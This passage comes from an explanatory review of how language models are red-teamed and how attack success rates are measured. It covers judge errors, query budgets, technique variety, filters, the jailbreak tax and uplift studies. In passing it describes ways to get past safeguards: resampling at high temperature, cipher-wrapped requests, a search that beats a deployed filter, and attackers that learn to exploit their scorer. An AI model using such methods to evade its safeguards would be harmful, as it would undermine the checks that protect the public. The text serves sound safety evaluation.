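An automated attacker built on a commercial model may refuse to attack. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. The models with the most safety training refuse in sensitive areas such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge in the Llama Scout test.

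The most capable model is not always the best available attacker, because it may refuse to write attacks. A large developer can avoid this problem by using an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as Wallace and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Outside testers usually have to find a public model that doesn't refuse, which may be weaker.

An attacker's refusals can also make a target look safer than it is. If the chatbot that must never name a colour faces an attacker that refuses to write about colours, the test will record no successful attacks, just as it would if the chatbot had resisted every attack. This error is likely to be largest for the most dangerous subjects, where attackers refuse most often and developers most need to know about failures. A test report should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's.

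### Replacing people or combining them with programs

The main arguments for replacing human attackers are that automated attackers scale and that they are improving. A developer can run one on every new version of a model and get enough attacks to train on. In the table, humans beat a search that was run once and a set of attacks that are now old. Later automated attackers will also be built on stronger models. The case for replacement is strongest where the goal is clear and a program can check the result, as in a prompt injection that has to trigger a particular action.

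Automated red teaming is weaker where nobody has yet defined the failure. Dheekonda says that skilled people still do better than Dreadnode's agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. He also says that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers, so his claim is an informed opinion. OpenAI, whose automated attacker did much better than people, still calls human red teaming a critical part of its safety work and plans to continue it.

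Success rates alone don't show whether human red teamers are worth keeping, because that depends on whether they find failures that the program misses. Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures mean that people could have added nothing to GPT-Red's 84%, if they broke only scenarios that it also broke, or raised the combined total to 97%, if they broke only scenarios that it didn't. In the 2025 contest, people broke every scenario that the search broke and nine more.

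A person and a program can also work together on the same attack. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the approach and programs try the variations. Their data provide little support for this, since hybrid efforts succeeded less often than purely automated ones. But the lower success rate is only weak evidence against it, because some users probably turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would leave the hybrid group with the harder cases.

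The large developers use both human and automated red teaming. OpenAI said in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that it used manual, automated and mixed methods. Gray Swan has built an automated attacker called Shade but still runs contests for people. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported in October that the latest contest offered $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 a year earlier. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the contest. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, the targets were agents running in the same software that customers use.

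Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. Larger prizes may therefore be necessary. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at misleading chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, such as how to set up the test environment. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new people. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

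## What a count of successful attacks measures

The comparisons of people and programs in the previous section each counted a different thing as one success, such as a user's whole effort on a puzzle or a scenario that anyone in a crowd broke. Comparisons between two models or two attack programs often have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates is meaningful. They argue that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

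### What a success rate estimates

They start with an analogy to medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to predict how future patients will do. Statisticians call the figure from the trial an *estimate*, and the unknown survival rate in the wider population the *estimand*. If the trial had counted two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one, the two figures would estimate different things, and recruiting more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

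An attack success rate is also an estimate, although published reports are often vague about what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues propose fixing this with a threat model in three parts. The success criterion $s$ defines which responses count as failures. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ defines which forbidden requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, controls and may spend. Together they determine the estimand, which is the probability that the attacker succeeds on a goal $P$ drawn at random:

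$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s = 1 \text{ under conditions } \mathcal{C} \,\right]$$

A real test can only approximate this, using a judge in place of the criterion and a list of prompts in place of the distribution.

Comparing two rates is sound if their estimands are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and if each rate measures its own estimand accurately, which is *measurement validity*. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a tester could define a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such failures perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

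The prompts can also be a poor match for the goals. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, models often "failed" on the questions even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many were harmless. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the model providers' policies would forbid. They judged that answering one of the ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Some of the ten ask only whether the model *can* do something.

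Chu and colleagues highlighted that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on questions about political activities, more than 80% of the time, even though OpenAI bans such uses. The simpler explanation for the high rate is that the questions in that category were milder. Any comparison between categories of harm could be skewed in this way unless someone has checked that the prompts are equally difficult.

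### One attempt or many

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts goals, not attacks. A goal often counts as a success if any of several attempts works. If a prompt succeeds 2% of the time and the attacker sends it 100 times, with each reply independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

One tester could therefore report 2% and another 87% for the same prompt and the same model, and both would be right.

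Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a well-known 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. But they used one reply per request for GCG, while for their own attack they generated 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

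Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings mattered by repeating the experiment with 49 replies per prompt at every setting. The most important setting was *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, about 20% of single replies succeeded at nearly every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

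Success rates can vary across goals in very different ways and still have the same average. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals, and on average 2% of single attempts succeed.

| How the chances are spread | Goals achieved with 1 try each | Goals achieved with 100 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2 | 87 |
| Ten goals have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2 | 10 |
| Two goals always succeed, the rest never | 2 | 2 |

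At low temperatures, the real prompts were closer to the bottom row, because most either almost always worked or almost never did. Raising the temperature made some prompts less likely to work but gave others a small chance instead of almost none, and a small chance is often enough to succeed at least once in 49 tries. Calculating a success rate per goal from an average rate per attempt therefore requires knowing how the chances are spread across prompts.

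The same researchers then tested the simplest possible attack, repeating the question. They asked the smaller Llama 2 chat model each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, which allowed each attack about 50 tries, the best of the 17 attacks (LAA) reached 88% on this model and AutoDAN reached 58%.

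The 83% isn't strictly comparable with those figures, because it comes from a different judge. High-temperature text is also often garbled, and a judge has 50 chances to misread it. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies would accept at least one of 50 harmless replies about 39% of the time. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt attacks that haven't been compared with this baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces an attack that uses many tries show that it beats plain repetition.

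Budgets matter just as much for current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models against an attacker built on Gemini 4 Argon. The most robust target, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

To compare attackers fairly, researchers also have to report how much training each one received. Ma and colleagues compared their own program with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, first on equal budgets and then with each trained for as long as its designers recommend. With the recommended training, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, but Ma and colleagues' program was still the strongest against eight defences. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures which attacker does most with a given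 budget, and the second measures which does most when run as intended.

*PISmith* (2026), which introduced the second of those attackers, reports single-try and ten-try figures for the trained attackers but only single-try figures for older attacks. Readers can compare the single-try figures, but comparing PISmith's ten-try figure with an older attack's single-try figure would repeat the mistake in the GCG comparison.

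### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a target gives 1,000 responses, of which 10 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a success rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged responses, about 15%, are real failures. In general, if TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the rate it reports will on average be

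$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

This error is worst for robust models, because false positives make up a larger share of the responses the judge flags. If 900 of the 1,000 responses were harmful, the same judge would give a success rate of 81.5%, and more than 99% of the flagged responses would be harmful. If none were harmful, the measured success rate would still be 5%, all of it from false positives.

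A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$ and recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false positive rate can greatly change the corrected rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses but the tester assumed 4%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, more than double the true one. Measuring a false positive rate precisely enough to avoid this error takes thousands of hand-labelled responses.

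Using the same judge for two models doesn't make the comparison fair, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses. Testers often publish only the judge's overall accuracy, which would not reveal the problem.

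There is some evidence that this happens in practice. The paper that introduced LAA reports its results on two Claude models using two different judges. A judge that follows fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which model appears safer depends on the judge. The paper also reports that both kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, which rarely happened with other models.

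The length of a response can also affect the judge's verdict. HarmBench reports that success rates fell when targets wrote longer responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful response shouldn't usually make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge makes different errors on long responses than on short ones.

### Searching against the judge

All of this assumes that the judge marks a fixed set of responses. In automated red teaming, the judge usually also guides the search, and the search often stops as soon as the judge marks a response as a successful attack.

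Suppose a program uses the same judge and attacks the same target, which gives a harmful response 1% of the time. The program makes up to 100 independent attempts at each of 1,000 goals, moving on to the next goal once the judge flags a response. Each attempt has a 5.85% chance of being flagged, so the program will report success on about 998 goals. As before, only about 15% of the flagged responses are harmful, so about 150 of those successes are real. The judge is as accurate as before, but it now has up to 100 chances per goal to make a mistake.

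Stopping early also hides real failures. If the program had made all 100 attempts at every goal, the target would have given at least one harmful response for about 63% of the goals. The reported rate of nearly 100% is too high, yet the saved responses leave out most of the goals on which the target can fail.

Real searches are probably worse than this, because they build on attempts that scored well and can learn to exploit their scorer. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ that did learn to exploit its scorer.

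*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that its evolutionary attacker had a 100% success rate against all 36 models it attacked, from Llama 2 to Grok 4.1. The judge, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, scored candidates during the search, and the search for each request ended when the judge accepted a response. The reported success rate is based on the same judge's verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that when the judge wrongly accepts a response, the program counts the request as solved and never returns to it, so the judge's errors accumulate in the result.

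Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their judge, Qwen, by having GPT-4 and a larger model from Mistral mark 365 saved responses again. All three models agreed on 80% of the responses, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.72, well above the 0.49 that Ganguli and colleagues found among people. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that Qwen was the strictest of the three, so either of the other two would have produced higher success rates.

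However, their table of disagreements shows the opposite. As labelled, Qwen accepted 237 of the 365 responses as successful attacks, the Mistral model accepted 223 and GPT-4 only 189. Qwen and GPT-4 disagreed on 60 responses, and Qwen was the more lenient on 54 of them. The labels could be the wrong way round, but the researchers say they chose a sample in which about 70% of the responses were successes, which fits the table better than their conclusion does. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the responses that Qwen accepted. GPT-4 may be too lenient as well, since it counted more successes than human judges did in the AutoDAN experiments.

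Alotaibi and Ahmed also re-marked the accepted responses using the judge instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and the rate stayed at 100%. But they did not use the benchmarks' own judge models, and they rechecked only responses that Qwen had already accepted. They say the most valuable next step would be for human reviewers and a judge not used in the search to mark a sample of the successes.

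The 100% success rate was also measured without a fixed limit on attempts. In the runs with saved query counts, REPRO needed a median of 24 queries per request and a maximum of 5,589. The paper lists its results alongside published figures for PAIR, which was designed to use about 20 queries per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed took all the published figures from the original papers, which used different judges and model versions, and they say the tables are not a controlled comparison.

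The 36 results are also not independent. REPRO keeps a library of methods that grows from run to run, and it can include up to eight earlier successes in its first batch of 24 prompts. It therefore had more methods to draw on against models tested later. The median was 24 queries, so the first batch was enough for more than half of the requests, but it isn't clear how much of this was due to the earlier successes.

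A success rate of 100% for every model also doesn't show which models are harder to attack. The number of queries is more informative. On AdvBench requests, REPRO needed an average of 24 queries against Grok 3 Mini and 231 against GPT-4o-mini, although its success rate was 100% for both.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Even with an accurate judge and a fixed budget, many successful attacks may be variations on only a few. This matters most when developers use the attacks to train a model to resist them.

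Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a direct test by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They used reinforcement learning to retrain two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last row of the table gives the result for whichever of the three worked best.

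| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Hard tasks on which the retrained model was still vulnerable | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith scored better on both of the usual measures, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. PISmith's attacks also covered about twice as many tasks (385 compared with 187), so covering more tasks did not produce a more robust model either.

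With only 40 tasks, a gap of eight between the two retrained models would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if they were equally vulnerable. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They had also chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

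The researchers think repetition explains at least part of the gap. When an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick on task after task. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else. By the researchers' measure, both tools stopped finding much that was new at an early stage of their training.

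PISmith and RL-Hammer both have checks meant to keep their attacks varied, but the checks measure differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Shelar and Desell's method had a related problem. It kept many groups, or species, of prompts alive, but the best prompts did not stay different in meaning.

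The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique instead. The attacker gets an extra reward when an attack works and uses a technique that the system hasn't recorded before. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request, to keep it from abandoning the user's task whenever something looks suspicious.

On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that could revise their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks against the three models tested this way. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% versus 61.86%.

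These results are promising, but they don't show how much the reward for new techniques contributed, because PIPETTE also changed how the agent was trained. The first experiment is better evidence about variety because both copies of the model had the same kind of training, but the two sets of attacks may have differed in ways other than variety.

Counting techniques also requires a way to tell them apart. Damianakis and Psounis note that existing lists of prompt injection techniques have overlapping categories, so one attack could count as two techniques. They add that the red teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google hasn't published its categories or how many the system covered. Without the categories, a count of techniques is as hard to interpret as a count of attacks.

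### What a report should state

The criticism by Chouldechova and colleagues applies when someone uses a success rate to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. They say explicitly that it doesn't apply to red teaming meant to find out whether a failure is possible. One well-documented example is enough for that purpose.

For such claims, they recommend defining what the rate measures before running the test, checking that complying with each prompt would count as a failure, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack. Few studies do this, and it is often impossible to fix afterwards because most researchers don't save enough detail to recalculate the rate.

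The count depends on the success criterion as well as the budget. *SecPO* (2026), which introduces a training method against prompt injection, examined 140 attacks that still worked on one benchmark after training. In 75 of them, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and also finished the user's task, which makes the attack harder to notice. A tester who counted only those attacks would report about half as many successes.

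The same paper reports the cost of attacks, which is still informative when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Training raised the average cost of a successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B from $5.92 to $34.90, and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. These averages exclude failed attacks, so an attacker would spend more than this per success.

A report should also give the number of goals, because small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%, even before allowing for errors by the judge.

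A usable report on the chatbot that must never name a colour might contain the following (invented) entries.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Version 3 of the chatbot, with its message filter on and its normal temperature |
| Goals | 200 requests sampled from real users' questions about colours |
| Success criterion | The reply tells the reader the colour they asked about; an orange in a list of fruit doesn't count |
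| Attacker | Black-box access, a named public model with published instructions, no training on this target, nothing carried over between goals |
| Attacker's refusals | The attacker refused to attempt 4 of the 200 goals |
| Budget and result | 30 goals achieved within 10 queries each, 70 within 100 |
| Baseline | Repeating the plain request 100 times achieved 44 goals |
| Judge | Not used in the search; on 500 hand-labelled replies from this test, it caught 92% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of other replies |
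| Variety | Two people sorted the 70 successful attacks into six techniques, with published definitions; 51 attacks used the same one |

Another tester could use these entries to compare a new attack with this one at 10 or 100 queries. The chatbot's developer could see that the search achieved only 26 more goals than plain repetition and that one technique accounts for most of the successes.

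## What a failure found in testing shows about real-world risk

Even with all those entries filled in, the chatbot's developer wouldn't know how much harm to expect from it. A red team usually tests whether the target will produce a bad reply. For that reply to hurt anyone, someone has to send the input, and the deployed system has to let it through despite its filters, monitoring and account bans. The reply also has to be correct and usable and add something to what the person could already do, and the person has to act on it.

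If $N$ is the number of requests and each $p$ is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have happened, then

$$\text{expected harms} = N \cdot p_{\text{sent}} \cdot p_{\text{passed}} \cdot p_{\text{usable}} \cdot p_{\text{adds}} \cdot p_{\text{acted on}}$$

Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and one in 10 million would draw a dangerous reply. The filters miss 10% of these replies, half of those that get through are usable, a fifth of the usable ones add something the recipient didn't already have, and 1% of the people who receive those act on them. That comes to 0.01 harms a day, or about four a year. But if the senders keep rewording their requests until the filters miss them, $p_{\text{passed}}$ is close to 1 and the total rises to about 37 a year. These numbers are invented. Nobody has good estimates for all five steps, though there is some evidence on each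 of the first four.

### How often the input turns up

Finding a failure by search says little about how common it is. Take the failure that occurs once in 10 million ordinary requests. A test of 10,000 such requests has only a 0.1% chance of including it:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests will occur about 100 times a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day. A search might find that failure in minutes, because it looks for whatever raises the score, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the failure happens 100 times a day or never. For example, the search that led the toy chatbot to list an orange didn't measure how many users would ever make such a request.

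The opposite error is to read too much into a clean test. If 10,000 independent tries produce no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is given by

$$(1 - p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.03\%$$

At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10 million would take about 30 million tries without a failure.

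The limit on the failure rate also holds only for inputs like those tested. For example, a fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro never got past the PIGuard filter, but Nasr and colleagues' search often did. More tries with the fixed attack would have tightened the limit without revealing that other attacks could get through.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk from a large number of requests using a small sample. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so even a request it nearly always refuses has some probability of drawing a harmful reply. In a sample of 1,000 requests that were all refused, this probability was higher for some requests than for others.

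The method measures this probability for every request in the sample and looks at the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest requests in the sample and extend the curve to larger $n$. The curve's form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

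In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest request fails |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The measured probabilities are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrank by a third when the sample grew tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase.

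To test the method, the researchers had a model without safety training write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, predictions were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give the developer a false sense of security.

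The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a failure needs attention, but not to predict how many times it will occur.

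Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it is quick to compute. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would cause a failure more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request looks dangerous.

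Red teams can use the method to plan a search. Jones and colleagues used it to choose whether to spend a fixed budget on many requests from a cheap attacker model or fewer from a better one. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice was correct 79% of the time.

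The main limitation is that the test requests must come from the same source as real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest using past requests or a small public trial. That may work for ordinary use, but attackers change their requests in response to the model. The experiments also stopped at 100,000 requests for most measures, far below the billions a popular model receives.

### What the deployed system stops

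Many red teams attack a model before its release, when parts of the final system may be missing. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, note that even a pre-release version with its safety filters on may lack policy enforcement and the tools for detecting and responding to misuse. A failure found at this stage can therefore overstate the risk from the finished product. A test after release includes these safeguards, but by then users already have access. Tests of complete live systems, such as GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine, are rare.

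The best evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They applied the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and ran the exchanges through the filter Anthropic uses on its stronger models. For most of the jailbreaks, the filter caught nearly every exchange. A few that hid the request in a complicated cipher got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they also reduced the model's accuracy on test questions by about a third.

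Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search aimed at the filter itself, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The filter therefore stops people who reuse most known jailbreaks, but not someone who can run the best available search against it.

That result covers only the filter. An outsider running such a search would probably have to send many requests that the filter blocks, and the company could notice the pattern and ban the account. The experiment doesn't show how often such bans would happen, or how many new accounts a banned attacker could open.

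Another study suggests that safeguards may hardly slow down ordinary users with dangerous questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology training access to several leading models of 2025 and asked them to solve problems relevant to biological weapons. In their written comments, 89.6% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. However, language models assessed these comments, and someone who got around a refusal easily might not have mentioned it. The tasks were also test questions with legitimate uses, so the safeguards may not have been meant to block all of them.

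### Whether the reply is any good

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still produce nonsense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic judge that scores each reply as

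$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees enthusiastically but contains no information gets a score of about 0. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and compared the ratings with several automatic judges. Looking for refusal phrases, as AutoDAN's main metric does, overstated the harmfulness of replies by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale. StrongREJECT's judge was off by 0.01.

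Souly and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks for overcoming refusals in safety-trained models also tended to make models less capable, so their answers were worse. They ran two experiments to separate ability from willingness. In one, they gave jailbroken requests to a model with its safety training removed, which would answer them without a jailbreak. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.

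A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can check instructions for building a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, much like the chatbot that must never name a colour. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

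$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% before the restriction to 45% after the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% and was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak overcame refusals. On questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its own safety training, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put one that greatly reduces accuracy above one that preserves it.

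PAIR had one of the highest taxes in these tests, but Souly and colleagues had found it to be among the few jailbreaks that produced useful answers. The difference may come from how each team measured quality. If PAIR's rewriting changes a number in a mathematics problem, the answer will be wrong. An open question can be reworded heavily and still get a useful answer, and an answer doesn't have to be correct to score well with StrongREJECT's judge.

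Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaking reduced accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that among newer Claude models, the more capable ones lost less. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

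The choice of jailbreaks is probably part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues used 28, of which 19 hid the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. None needed another model to rewrite the question. The attacks with the largest losses in the earlier study did, and a stronger target can't recover information that the rewriting has removed. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and counted the best, as a serious attacker might, which makes the losses smaller.

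Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on tasks that require reasoning. The average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, the loss averaged 40%. But the strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume jailbreaks will make a model less capable.

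### How serious the reply would be

A success rate counts a usable answer the same whether it is trivial or dangerous. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, propose a score that depends on severity. Three language models judge whether each reply refuses, offers a safe alternative or gives harmful help, and they rate the severity of harmful help as low, medium or high. If the judges agree, a safe alternative scores 0.5, a refusal scores 0, and harmful help scores −0.17, −0.33 or −0.5, depending on severity. A legal or ethical disclaimer in a harmful reply reduces the penalty by up to a fifth. If the judges disagree about the type of reply, the score drops by up to 0.1.

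In one test, an attacker tried 989 requests on nine open models and could continue for up to five rounds. By the end, most of the models had failed on nearly every request.

| Model | Attack success rate | Severity-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 98.6% | −0.363 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% | −0.338 |
| Domyn-small-9B | 98.3% | −0.329 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 95.9% | −0.266 |

Olmo failed slightly less often than Qwen3, but the judges rated its failures as more serious. The score can therefore distinguish models whose success rates are all close to 100%. However, it reflects more than severity, because a model also gains points for offering safe alternatives instead of refusing outright.

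The severity ratings are guesses based on the text of the reply. Nobody checked whether the financial advice would work or how much money it could cost anyone. The targets had standing instructions, which a bank's customer normally couldn't set, to play an expert who explains financial crimes without moral judgement. The models had at most 72 billion parameters. Dimino and colleagues work at Domyn, which appears to have made one of the models, though that model did not rank first.

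### Whether the reply adds anything

A correct answer gives an attacker little help if they could easily have found it elsewhere. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. That makes the replies easy to mark and safe to publish, but it also means that a perfect score is no evidence that the model gave an attacker anything new.

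Measuring what a model adds requires a comparison with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest such experiment in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the experiment mostly measures what AI help adds without them.

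Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. A higher share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this could also be chance. They also tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

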